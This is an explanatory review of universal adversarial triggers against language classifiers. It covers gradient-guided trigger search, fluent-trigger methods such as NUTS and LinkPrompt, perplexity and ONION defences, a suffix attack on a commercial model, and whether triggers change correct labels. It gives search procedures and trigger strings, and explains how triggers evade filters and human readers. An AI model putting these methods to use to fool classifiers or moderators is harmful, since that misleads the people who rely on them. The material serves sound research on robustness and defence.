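# Natural-looking universal adversarial triggers and their extension to new language tasks

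## What a universal trigger is and what the first ones lacked

A universal adversarial trigger is a short, fixed sequence of words that makes a language model answer wrongly when added to any input. For example, when the same three words are added to the start of every film review, a program that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable gets most of the favourable ones wrong. Researchers study such triggers as a security problem and to find out what a model has learned.

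The idea came from image classification. According to *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021), work published in 2017 first showed that a single faint pattern of pixel changes can fool a classifier on most images. Text has no real counterpart to a faint change, because anyone who reads the input can see the trigger. Much of the later research concerns how a reader would judge the trigger.

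Most attacks on text deal with one input at a time. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) describe a news story about the South African township of Soweto. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved a classifier from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. The attacker needs access to the model to work out a new change for each story. With a universal trigger, the attacker does the computation once. Anyone can then paste the words into any input without access to the model, as Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They also value triggers for analyzing models, because a sequence that works regardless of context reveals a general habit of the model, while a one-off attack may reveal only a quirk of one sentence.

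### Two tasks: sentiment and inference

Most of the experiments use two tasks. The first is sentiment analysis, in which the model decides whether the author of a text has a positive or negative opinion. The usual test is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of 11,855 sentences from film reviews. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced it. Human judges rated the sentences on a scale that the dataset divides into five classes. Work on triggers mostly uses a simpler version that drops the neutral sentences and keeps two labels, or correct answers. For example, a sentence that calls a film "thoroughly delightful" is labelled "positive". This version has 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing.

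Natural language inference (NLI) is about pairs of sentences. Given a premise, the model decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or can't be true (contradiction). The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced, has 570,152 such pairs. About 2,500 crowd workers produced them. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one new caption for each of the three labels. The instructions gave this example for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

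- entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Four more workers labelled about a tenth of the pairs again. At least three of the five judgements agreed for 98% of these pairs, so what counts as a wrong answer is fairly clear for most pairs. How the original workers wrote their sentences matters a great deal for triggers, as explained below.

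### How the search finds a trigger

Wallace and colleagues treat the trigger as the solution to an optimisation problem:

$$\hat{a}=\arg\min_{a}\ \operatorname{E}_{x}\big[\,L\big(f(a\oplus x),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)\,\big]$$

Here $a$ is a candidate trigger, $\hat{a}$ is the best one, $x$ is an input from the data, and $\oplus$ joins trigger and input into one text for the model $f$. The attacker picks a target label $y_{\text{target}}$, for instance "negative" when the inputs are all positive reviews. The loss $L$ is small when the model gives the target label a high probability. The attack minimises the expected loss over all inputs rather than the loss on a single input, which makes the trigger universal.

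A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion three-word triggers, too many to try. The search therefore uses the model's gradient, which requires access to the model's internals.

It begins with neutral words, "the the the" in the case of sentiment, and puts them in front of a batch of inputs. It runs the model and computes how the loss would respond to a small shift in each trigger word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. It averages this gradient over the batch. In image attacks one could simply take a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, but a small step from the embedding of "the" lands on no word at all. So the search borrows a device from Ebrahimi and colleagues and estimates the effect of a complete swap with a first-order approximation:

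$$\text{estimated change in loss}(w)=(v_w-v_{\text{now}})\cdot g_i$$

The vector $v_{\text{now}}$ is the embedding of the current word in position $i$, $v_w$ is the embedding of a possible replacement $w$ from the vocabulary, and $g_i$ is the averaged gradient at that position. The lower the result, the more promising the word. Since the current word is the same for every replacement, the ranking requires only one dot product per vocabulary word. For the models in the study, scoring the whole vocabulary took less computation than running the model once.

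The estimate is a straight-line extrapolation, so it can be badly off for a word whose embedding is far from the current word's. The search therefore uses it only to shortlist words (20 per position for sentiment, 40 for SNLI), then runs the model with each one to measure the actual loss. Beam search goes through the trigger from left to right and keeps the few best partial versions at each position. The procedure repeats with new batches until the trigger stops changing.

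For sentiment and NLI, Wallace and colleagues kept only the best version at each position, because a wider beam improved the results little or not at all. A longer shortlist helped much more. They also tried several random starting points and found that the runs ended with similar losses, which they took as a sign that many effective triggers exist. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a trigger with another quality, such as readable English.

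### The 2019 results

The study built its triggers on development data and evaluated them on test data. The sentiment model was an LSTM, a recurrent neural network common at the time. The NLI figures below are for the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM), another recurrent network. All these models are now several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

| Task | Label of the attacked inputs | Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
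|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | positive | zoning tapping fiennes | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| SST | negative | comedy comedy blutarsky | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| SNLI | entailment | nobody | 89.49% | 0.03% |
| SNLI | neutral | nobody | 84.62% | 0.53% |
| SNLI | contradiction | joyously | 86.31% | 73.31% |

In sentiment analysis, adding one word cut accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and adding ten cut it to 13%, but ten stray words are much easier to notice. On SNLI, a single word in front of the hypothesis was enough to mislead the model, and it also misled a model that the search had not used. With different loss functions, the method made reading-comprehension models return an answer the attacker had chosen and made the language model GPT-2 generate offensive text.

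### Why the search could not use sentiment words

With an unrestricted vocabulary, the search finds easy triggers for film reviews, such as putting "amazing" in front of a negative review so that the model classifies it as positive. Wallace and colleagues considered such triggers degenerate and used a published list to exclude sentiment words from the vocabulary.

Later work shows the effect of leaving them in. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) reran the 2019 method on SST and got "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 0.91 to 0.09. Even without a search, putting "bad bad bad" in front of each review cut accuracy to 0.38. That is hard to call a failure of the model, since a review that opens with "bad bad bad" is arguably more negative. Ebrahimi and colleagues had seen the same problem with word swaps. Replacing "good"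 with "bad" in "this was a good movie" changes the sentiment, so a competent model should change its answer.

The word list removes words that express an opinion, but not neutral words that often appear in favourable reviews. "Comedy", which appears twice in one of the 2019 triggers, describes a genre. Yet Arockiaraj and colleagues found that it was the third most frequent word in SST's positive sentences, after "good" and "funny", excluding stop words and words like "film". A model that treats "comedy" as a sign of praise has learned a pattern in its training data. This looks like a more genuine error than the response to "bad bad bad".

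### SNLI triggers and the habits of crowd workers

On SNLI, such regularities explain much of the result. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it could not do inference, but it still got 67% of SNLI right, compared with about 34% for always guessing the most common label.

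Their explanation is that workers who had to write sentences quickly relied on a few tricks. To contradict a caption, they added a negation, described someone sleeping, or put in a cat where the photo showed a dog. For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose. For an entailed one, they made the caption vaguer, turning "dog" into "animal". The example in the instructions may have encouraged this, since "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick" all match patterns that became typical of their labels. Together, these patterns, which researchers call dataset artifacts, let a model succeed without comparing the two sentences, though they don't make any single pair wrong. ESIM scored 92.6% on the test pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 71.3% on the others.

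The problem isn't limited to SNLI. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the same kind of test to ten datasets and recommended it for every new one. Replacing crowd workers with large language models doesn't remove the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on sentences written by these models.

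To see whether triggers exploit these artifacts, Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in SNLI's hypotheses by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(word, label)=\log\frac{p(word, label)}{p(word)\,p(label)}$$

"Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction. The ten trigger words they list for pushing answers towards contradiction, among them "sleeping" and "cats", all rank above the 97th percentile. They then showed that counting words in the training data was enough to produce a trigger, without any search. They took words with high scores for contradiction and placed them in front of entailed hypotheses. "No", "tv" and "naked" each cut the accuracy of another NLI model, Decomposable Attention, to below 4%.

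The match is looser for triggers meant to push answers towards entailment. "Conspicuous", a word the search chose, is only at the 22nd percentile, and these attacks mostly failed. The authors suspect that the models tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats many words of the premise, and a fixed trigger can't create that overlap for every pair.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, generated 256 random word sequences and kept the most damaging one. With three words, this cut ESIM's accuracy on SNLI entailment pairs to 0.36%, almost matching the gradient-guided search, which reached zero. On positive film reviews, the random method cut accuracy only to 49%, against 19% for the search. Sentiment is therefore the better test of an attack's quality, since a near-zero score on SNLI entailment mostly reflects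 the SNLI models. This makes the most dramatic figure in the 2019 paper less impressive as evidence for the search.

"Nobody" may not even fool the model, because *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) argues that such triggers change the meaning of NLI examples, making the model's new answer correct.

### What the first triggers lacked

The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" does not look like the start of a film review because the search objective rewards only the model's wrong answer, and the method chooses a word for each position without checking whether it fits the words around it.

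Even a crude filter could detect this trigger. Song and colleagues found that its words occur an average of 14 times in SST, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary inputs. The gap somewhat overstates how easy detection would be, because very common words such as "the" raise the ordinary average, and a genuine review that names an obscure actor also contains rare words. But the same three rare words appearing in a row in input after input would soon be noticed.

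Word counts take no account of order, so researchers also use a language model to judge how natural a trigger is. For a text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the language-model loss is the average improbability of each token given the ones before it, and perplexity is its exponential:

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}),\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{\text{loss}}$$

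A loss of 5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 148, which means that the language model's uncertainty about the next token is on average the same as if it were choosing among 148 equally likely ones. A loss of 10 corresponds to a perplexity of about 22,000. Lower values indicate more predictable text. Song and colleagues and Arockiaraj and colleagues both use GPT-2 to compute these values. Arockiaraj and colleagues saw perplexities of up to 100,000 among the word sequences their search considered.

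Wallace and colleagues knew that their triggers read badly. They called for grammatical triggers that work anywhere in an input, partly for stealth and partly because readable triggers are easier to learn from. They also wanted triggers that work on other datasets or even other tasks, since all the models they had attacked on a given task shared the same training data. They did not ask for triggers that leave the label unchanged. Their only safeguard against changing the label was the list of sentiment words, and they used nothing like it for SNLI.

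## Making triggers read like English, and what it costs in strength

A researcher who wants a "natural" trigger may want one that is probable, grammatical, or unsuspicious. A probable trigger has a low loss under a language model such as GPT-2, while an unsuspicious one doesn't seem odd to someone reading the input. Software can easily check whether a trigger is probable or grammatical, but only readers can judge whether it is unsuspicious.

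A phrase can be probable or grammatical and still not fit its context. "Related Articles" is very probable text because many web pages contain it, but in the middle of a film review it would look like a copying error. "He was jailed", one of the triggers discussed below, is correct English, but it would puzzle anyone who saw it before a caption about two dogs.

Input length also matters. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) used the 2019 method to find a three-token trigger for a fake-news detector and added it to the end of news articles. The detector's accuracy fell to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. They then asked 78 people to rate the readability of articles out of ten. With the trigger, the average rating fell from 7.4 to 7.0 for 500-word articles and stayed at 7.4 for 250-word articles. So even a clumsy trigger can go unnoticed in a long text, although these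 readers had no reason to look for tampering.

### Searching only among fluent phrases

Most of the sequences that the 2019 search considers are gibberish. Song and colleagues' method, Natural Universal Trigger Search (NUTS), searches only among phrases that a text generator produces.

The generator is an adversarially regularized autoencoder (ARAE). One part of it learns to compress sentences into vectors and to rebuild the sentences from them. Another part learns to turn random noise into vectors that resemble those of real sentences. After training on a corpus of about a billion words, ARAE can turn a random noise vector into a new, more or less fluent phrase. The search then works on the noise instead of the words:

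1. Draw a noise vector $n_0$ at random, let ARAE turn it into a phrase, and put the phrase in front of a batch of inputs.
2. Run the attacked classifier and compute how its loss on the correct label would respond to a small change in the noise. Because words are discrete, the gradient can't normally pass back through the generator, so the method uses a smooth approximation to the choice of each word.
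3. Move the noise in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the noise is now further than 10 from $n_0$, pull it back to that distance.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times.

In symbols, with step size $\eta$ and loss $L$, each update is

$$n_{t+1}=\Pi\big[\,n_t+\eta\,\nabla_{n_t}L\,\big]$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection in step 4. It leaves the noise alone inside the ball of radius 10 around $n_0$ and otherwise moves it to the nearest point on the surface. The projection is needed because ARAE has only learned to produce decent phrases from typical noise. Song and colleagues tried radii from 2 to 50. A small radius leaves little room to find a damaging phrase, and a large one leads to unnatural text.

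The whole procedure runs from 256 starting points, which gives 256 candidates. The method ranks them by

$$\text{score}=\text{accuracy under attack}+0.05\times\text{GPT-2 loss}$$

and keeps the lowest. One unit of GPT-2 loss therefore counts as much as five percentage points of accuracy.

Song and colleagues also report what happens without the GPT-2 term. For eight-word triggers against negative reviews, selection by strength alone gives a trigger that cuts accuracy to 7.68% and has a loss of 8.88. The full ranking gives one with an accuracy of 8.55% and a loss of 6.65. The scores are:

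$$0.0855+0.05\times 6.65=0.418\qquad\qquad 0.0768+0.05\times 8.88=0.521$$

The more fluent trigger is the better choice because it weakens the attack by less than one percentage point of accuracy while lowering perplexity from about 7,200 to about 770. For positive reviews, the attack weakens by only 0.11 points, and loss falls from 8.80 to 6.85. The accuracies come from the test set and are only illustrative, since the method generates its triggers on development data.

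### How strong and how natural the results are

Song and colleagues ran the 2019 method on the same sentiment classifier with the same vocabulary restrictions. Without a trigger, the classifier correctly labels 89.00% of positive reviews and 82.57% of negative ones.

| Reviews attacked | Trigger from the 2019 method | Accuracy | NUTS trigger | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | drown soggy timeout | 18.92% | but neither the | 43.01% |
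| negative | vividly riveting soar | 9.10% | combined energy efficiency | 19.96% |
| positive | collapses soggy timeout energy energy freshness intellect genitals | 15.51% | the accident forced the empty windows shut down | 26.95% |
| negative | sunny vitality blessed lifetime lifetime counterparts without pitfalls | 2.85% | will deliver a deeply affected children from parents | 8.55% |

The NUTS triggers are weaker throughout. The gap is widest for short triggers. Against positive reviews, it is 24 points with three words and 11 with eight. This makes sense because a longer phrase has more room for damaging words among the ones that grammar requires. Some of the difference is probably luck. Both methods did worse against positive reviews with eight words than with five, which suggests that neither reliably finds the best trigger.

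The ranking step does not explain the difference in readability. When Song and colleagues gave the 2019 method 256 starting points and the same ranking, its triggers did not become more natural or weaker.

On SNLI, both methods cut accuracy on entailment pairs to zero, so only the contradiction pairs allow a useful comparison. NUTS cut accuracy on those to 26.78% with eight words, and the 2019 method cut it to 23.02%. The NUTS triggers for SNLI are very natural in the first sense, with a lower GPT-2 loss than the original SNLI text.

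The evidence on grammar is thin. Two online grammar checkers found slightly fewer errors in the NUTS sentiment triggers than in those from the 2019 method. Scribens found errors in 12.50% of the words, against 15.63%, and Chegg Writing in 21.88%, against 28.13%. Each method's six sentiment triggers total only 32 words, so these percentages match 4 errors against 5 on Scribens and 7 against 9 on Chegg Writing. The gap was wider for the SNLI triggers on Chegg Writing (8.33% against 20.83%), but that too would be only 4 errors against 10. The checkers are also not very demanding, since they found little wrong with "drown soggy timeout".

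The study with human readers is more informative. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, saw 450 pairs of triggers, one from each method, and said which was more natural. Five workers judged each pair. They chose the NUTS trigger in 77.78% of judgements and the 2019 method's trigger in 10.93%, and answered "not sure" in the rest. When the triggers were shown in front of real inputs, the NUTS share fell to 61.16%.

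It is easy to be more natural than gibberish, so in a second test judges decided whether a single text was natural. The test used 225 texts of each kind, again with five judgements per text.

| Text | Judged natural | Judged unnatural | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input with NUTS trigger | 44.27% | 50.49% | 5.24% |
| Input with trigger from the 2019 method | 22.84% | 72.00% | 5.16% |
| Real text | 83.11% | 14.40% | 2.49% |

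A moderator who judged texts as these workers did would catch about half of the NUTS attacks and wrongly flag one genuine text in seven. That is an improvement for the attacker, but the attacks are still far from passing as ordinary text. Attentive readers would probably catch more, since the workers earned one cent per judgement, which gave them little reason to read carefully, and they accepted more than a fifth of the texts with 2019-style triggers.

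### The price of fluency

Song and colleagues conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between naturalness and strength. They base this on 256 candidates for eight-word triggers against negative reviews. On average, these cut accuracy to 23% (standard deviation 10 points) and had a GPT-2 loss of 7.93 (standard deviation 0.85). If fluency reduced strength, the candidates with the lowest accuracy would tend to have the highest loss, so accuracy and loss would have a clearly negative correlation. The correlation was -0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this size.

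Another experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. The authors tested 256 random phrases from ARAE, again without any gradient search, and compared the most damaging one with the best of the 256 random word sequences described earlier. The random sequences were stronger in all six sentiment comparisons. With eight words, the best random sequence cut accuracy on negative reviews to 20.07%, while the best fluent phrase cut it to 39.69%. On positive reviews the figures were close, at 41.58% for the random sequence and 43.23% for the fluent phrase. With three words against negative reviews, the gap was 34 points.

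Both findings can be true because the correlation compares phrases that all came from ARAE and so differ only moderately in fluency, while the second experiment measures how much strength is lost by limiting the search to such phrases. Strength is probably lost because a fluent phrase needs words like "the" and "from", which give the classifier little information about a film, whereas a random sequence can consist entirely of words that affect the prediction. Once a phrase contains those function words, its GPT-2 fluency score may have little to do with how much damage the remaining words do, so a more fluent phrase need not be a weaker trigger.

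The gradient search also recovers much of the lost strength. After the search, the average ARAE candidate (23%) was more damaging than the best of the 256 phrases that had not gone through it (39.69%). However, the correlation covers only one label and one length, so it only weakly supports a general claim.

### Adding fluency to the loss

An attacker can search an open vocabulary and penalise improbable text instead of restricting the search to a generator's output. Arockiaraj and colleagues do this with GPT-2's perplexity and a part-of-speech filter. *LinkPrompt* (Xu and Wang, 2024) applies the idea to a type of classifier that needs very little training data.

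Developers make such a classifier from a masked language model, here RoBERTa, which has learned to fill in missing words. They add a template such as "It was ___." to a film review and let the model fill the gap. "Good" counts as positive and "bad" as negative. A few examples of each label are enough to adapt the model.

*Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) showed that prompt-based classifiers inherit weaknesses from the language model they are built on. Its attack, AToP, finds triggers without using the classifier. It searches for words that stop RoBERTa from guessing the missing words in Wikipedia text, then adds them to the classifier's inputs. The best version, with five-token triggers, had an average attack success rate of 49.9% over six tasks, counting an attack as successful if any one of three triggers changed the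 answer. Random words succeeded about 18% of the time. AToP's triggers include "Videos Loading Replay" and "Email Cancel Send", which Xu and colleagues attribute to scraps of web pages left in RoBERTa's training data.

LinkPrompt adds a fluency term to AToP's loss. For a trigger $t$ of $\ell$ tokens:

$$L(t)=L_{\text{adv}}(t)+\alpha L_{\text{sem}}(t),\qquad L_{\text{sem}}(t)=-\frac{1}{\ell-1}\sum_{i=2}^{\ell}p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

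The first term is low when the model fails to guess the missing word, and the second is low when each trigger token is probable given the earlier ones. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two, and setting $\alpha=0$ gives AToP.

LinkPrompt's fluency term averages token probabilities, whereas GPT-2 loss averages their negative logarithms, so the two can rank triggers differently. Suppose the second and third tokens of one three-token trigger have probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.9, while those of another both have probabilities of 0.3. LinkPrompt's formula scores the first trigger higher, at 0.45 against 0.3, even though its second token almost never follows its first. Averaging negative logarithms gives the second trigger a much lower loss, about 1.2 against 5.8. A trigger can therefore score well on LinkPrompt's formula because it contains one very predictable pair of tokens, despite an unlikely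 pair elsewhere. "Ubisoft Bio Shock", a trigger LinkPrompt found, fits this pattern, since the last two words form the title of a video game and the first is the name of a different games company.

The term also does not account for the text around the trigger. The same trigger must work with any input, so Xu and Wang consider it unrealistic to expect the trigger to fit each input's meaning.

On every task, LinkPrompt beat AToP at some value of $\alpha$. The best success rates with five tokens were above 70% on all six tasks and close to 100% on three. Adding a fluency requirement can't improve the best possible value of the original objective, so the gain must come from a luckier search, from triggers that happen to work better on the finished classifiers, or from LinkPrompt having several values of $\alpha$ to choose from when AToP had only one.

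To measure naturalness, Xu and Wang asked ChatGPT to compare the same input with an AToP trigger and with a LinkPrompt trigger, using 300 inputs per dataset. ChatGPT preferred LinkPrompt in every setting, but the margin varied widely. With three-token triggers, it chose LinkPrompt for 51.85% of news stories and 90.42% of film reviews. The prompt always put the LinkPrompt version second, so any preference for the second sentence would inflate these figures, though it could hardly explain such a large gap between datasets. Unlike the study of NUTS, the test did not include real text for comparison.

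The triggers "Loading Results View", "Advertisement Copy Paste" and "Related Articles Sega Console Controller" are tidier than AToP's "disorder.[ edit", but they read like menu items and other web page labels. A model trained on web pages may well assign them high probability, but they would still seem out of place to a person reading a film review. Xu and Wang acknowledge among their limitations that the triggers lack naturalness in human evaluations.

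### Catching triggers by their perplexity

The simplest automatic defence rejects any input whose perplexity is above a threshold. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a version that uses the lowest threshold that still accepts all the original texts. Such a filter easily misses a short trigger in a long text. If a 100-token review has an average loss of 4 and the attacker adds three tokens with a loss of 10 each, the average rises only to about 4.17, and perplexity rises from 55 to 65.

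A finer test, ONION, removes one word at a time and uses GPT-2 to measure how the sentence's perplexity changes, as *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) explains. If the text becomes much more predictable without a word, that word is suspect. ONION is meant to find backdoor triggers, which an attacker plants in a model during training. A trigger whose words belong together should be harder to catch this way, because removing one word leaves the others just as out of place.

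Xu and Wang adapted this test to delete suspect words before classification. On film reviews, the average attack success rates before and after the filter were:

| Trigger length | AToP before | AToP after | LinkPrompt before | LinkPrompt after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 52.2% | 27.8% | 41.2% | 28.7% |
| 5 tokens | 62.6% | 41.6% | 75.4% | 54.8% |
| 7 tokens | 87.9% | 39.2% | 62.6% | 63.1% |

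LinkPrompt loses less on average, but the effect differs between strong and weak triggers. With five tokens, the filter cut the success rate of the stronger LinkPrompt triggers from almost 100% to 46%, while that of the weaker ones rose from 51% to 63%. Xu and Wang attribute this to the weight $\alpha$, since a higher value generally makes triggers more natural but less effective. If so, the trade-off between naturalness and strength also applies here, and the most damaging triggers are the easiest to filter out.

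A filter can help an attack because it also deletes words from the review, including ones that express the opinion. These deletions also reduce accuracy for ordinary users, by nearly 10 percentage points on film reviews and about 16 on hate speech, which is a large loss for a defence that leaves many attacks working. Xu and Wang suggest asking a large language model to judge naturalness instead.

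People can notice triggers that perplexity filters miss. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), some planted trigger sentences got past this kind of filter, but readers choosing among five samples picked out one kind of trigger with 97.1% accuracy.

Le and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't depend on how the trigger reads. The defender trains the classifier to respond strongly to certain secret words, which act as bait. An attacker's gradient search then tends to settle on these or similar words, and a second network detects the activity they cause inside the classifier. In most tests this caught up to 99% of attacks with less than 2% false alarms, though it failed against attackers who had access to the second network. The defence might also catch fluent triggers found by gradient search, but the experiments tested it only against the 2019 method.

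### Recent attacks without fluent text

Newer work still finds strong triggers that don't read like English. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) study short sequences that mislead language models used as classifiers. They begin by objecting that earlier triggers suit only one task or model.

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacks Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. Without access to gradients, the search edits a suffix at random, mostly with words from a list of about 110, and keeps the versions that most reduce Jev's confidence in the right answer on ten training documents. Nine suffixes, one per document dataset, changed Jev's answer for 114 of 264 new documents (43%), while a neutral note changed none.

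The suffix for encyclopedia entries, "is 'no' accurate for category of question below", flipped 63% of them. All its words are common, so a filter for rare words would not catch it, but a reader would see at once that it doesn't belong in an encyclopedia. Liu and colleagues did not try to make the suffixes fluent, and doing so might weaken them. When they altered the suffixes to find out which parts mattered, no altered version flipped more than 4% of the documents overall.

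## Does the trigger change the right answer?

A universal trigger is label-preserving if adding it doesn't change the correct answer. If the correct answer does change, a fall in accuracy measured against the original labels may only mean that the model gave the new correct answer.

A trigger's fluency does not determine whether it changes the right answer. A positive film review stays positive when the gibberish "zoning tapping fiennes" is added, because those words contain no opinion about the film, but adding the fluent sentence "I hated every minute" could make the review mixed or negative. Fluency can even make such a change more likely, because a fluent phrase usually has a meaning that becomes part of the input, whereas readers may dismiss stray words as noise.

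### Adding a statement to an inference

In the SNLI experiments, the trigger T goes in front of the hypothesis H. Suppose a reader takes the combined text to mean "T and H", so that both must be true.

The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". Adding the NUTS trigger "he was jailed" to the hypothesis adds the claim that someone was jailed. The premise doesn't support that claim, so it no longer entails the whole hypothesis. Song and colleagues report that this trigger cut ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.76% to 0.06%. If the trigger is read as an added claim, though, ESIM was usually correct not to output "entailment".

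The premise rules out the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch". Adding a second statement can't make it true, so the combination is still a contradiction. The correct label after adding the trigger is therefore:

| Label of H | Correct label of "T and H" |
|---|---|
| entailment | entailment if the premise also entails T, otherwise neutral or contradiction |
| neutral | neutral, or contradiction if the premise rules out the combination |
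| contradiction | contradiction, whatever T says |

This means that a near-zero score on entailment pairs may reflect correct behaviour, while new errors on contradiction pairs are real. The strongest NUTS trigger against contradiction pairs, "they are helping for training achievement for a", breaks off mid-phrase, so reading the combined text as "T and H" is a strain. A better example is the five-word trigger "he likes to inspire creativity", a complete but irrelevant sentence that cut ESIM's accuracy on contradiction pairs from 79.83% to 40.07%.

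If the argument is right, almost any added phrase should ruin accuracy on entailment pairs, even without a gradient search, and should do less damage on contradiction pairs. Song and colleagues found this pattern when they picked the most damaging of 256 random fluent phrases. With eight-word phrases, accuracy fell to 0.03% on entailment pairs but only to 42.79% on contradiction pairs.

Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, found a similar pattern with single words and a newer model, ELECTRA:

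| Word in front of the hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.23% | 86.70% | 91.06% |
| random word | 71.20% | 83.98% | 91.57% |
| word from the 2019 search | 25.78% | 25.76% | 83.63% |

These results don't show that the models reason about combined statements. Random word sequences that form no statement also cut accuracy on entailment pairs to almost zero, and many successful triggers are words associated with a particular label in SNLI, so a model can give a defensible answer by relying on those associations.

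### Where the argument is weaker

Many triggers are not statements. For example, "Nobody" in front of "a woman makes a purchase" looks more like a garbled denial than an extra claim. The rule for contradiction pairs holds only if the trigger doesn't negate what follows, because a trigger such as "it is false that" would make a contradicted hypothesis true.

The labels also depend on whether the two sentences describe the same event. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both describe the same boat. But if annotators always assumed a single event, "I had a sandwich for lunch today" would contradict a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court. SNLI reduces the problem by having both sentences describe the same photo.

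Under that convention, "he was jailed" might contradict the caption about the dogs instead of being neutral, but either way the pair is no longer an entailment. The convention matters more for neutral pairs, where the NUTS trigger "the man drowned in hospital and died in" cut accuracy from 86.52% to 3.26%. If a drowning in a hospital can't be part of the scene in the photo, many of the model's new answers on these pairs may be correct too.

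The obvious test is to ask people to relabel the pairs with the trigger in place. Neither Wallace and colleagues nor Song and colleagues report doing this. Some annotators would probably ignore the extra words and keep the old label, especially when the words are gibberish.

Wallace and colleagues suspect that models rely on word overlap, which may also help explain why contradiction pairs resist attack. It would explain why triggers rarely produce the answer "entailment", but not why they don't make models label more contradiction pairs neutral, which is the most common error. With the trigger "joyously", the Decomposable Attention model labelled 29.04% of contradiction pairs neutral and only 0.03% entailment.

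Verma and Agarwal suggest instead that many contradiction hypotheses already contain giveaway words that keep the model from changing its answer. By their count, the five words most closely tied to contradiction have a combined frequency of 312, against 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not compare contradiction pairs that contain such words with pairs that don't. Both explanations concern how models reach their answers, so they are compatible with the argument about which answers are correct.

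### Triggers for a fact-checking model

Fact checking has the same structure as NLI, with evidence in place of the premise and a claim in place of the hypothesis. The standard dataset is *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), which contains 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info" without seeing the original sentence. They agreed fairly well (a Fleiss kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

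Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, used the 2019 search on a RoBERTa model trained on FEVER to find single words to put in front of claims. Eight of the 18 best triggers were negations such as "nothing", "nobody" and "none". Putting one of these words in front of a supported claim can reverse its meaning, which makes "refuted" the correct answer.

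To avoid such words, they added a second model that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning, on a scale up to 5. The search then minimised a weighted sum of two losses, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$0.6\,L_{\text{fact-check}}+0.4\,L_{\text{similarity}}$$

The first loss is low when the fact-checking model predicts the attacker's target label. The second is low when the similarity model gives the top score to the original claim paired with the claim containing the trigger. When the two losses had equal weights, the search tended to keep its starting word, which changes little about the claim but also has little effect on the fact-checking model.

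The results below are F1 scores, averaged over the ten best triggers for each kind of attack. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises a model both for giving a label wrongly and for failing to give it when it should.

| Attack | No trigger | Plain trigger | With similarity objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| overall | 0.866 | 0.602 | 0.763 |
| supported to refuted | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 |
| supported to not enough info | 0.938 | 0.611 | 0.717 |
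| refuted to supported | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
| refuted to not enough info | 0.846 | 0.715 | 0.779 |
| not enough info to refuted | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.780 |
| not enough info to supported | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.821 |

More than half of the overall damage from plain triggers comes from turning "supported" into "refuted", where negation is most useful. Refuted claims are much harder to attack. This fits the argument about combined statements, since an extra word can easily make a true claim false but seldom does the reverse.

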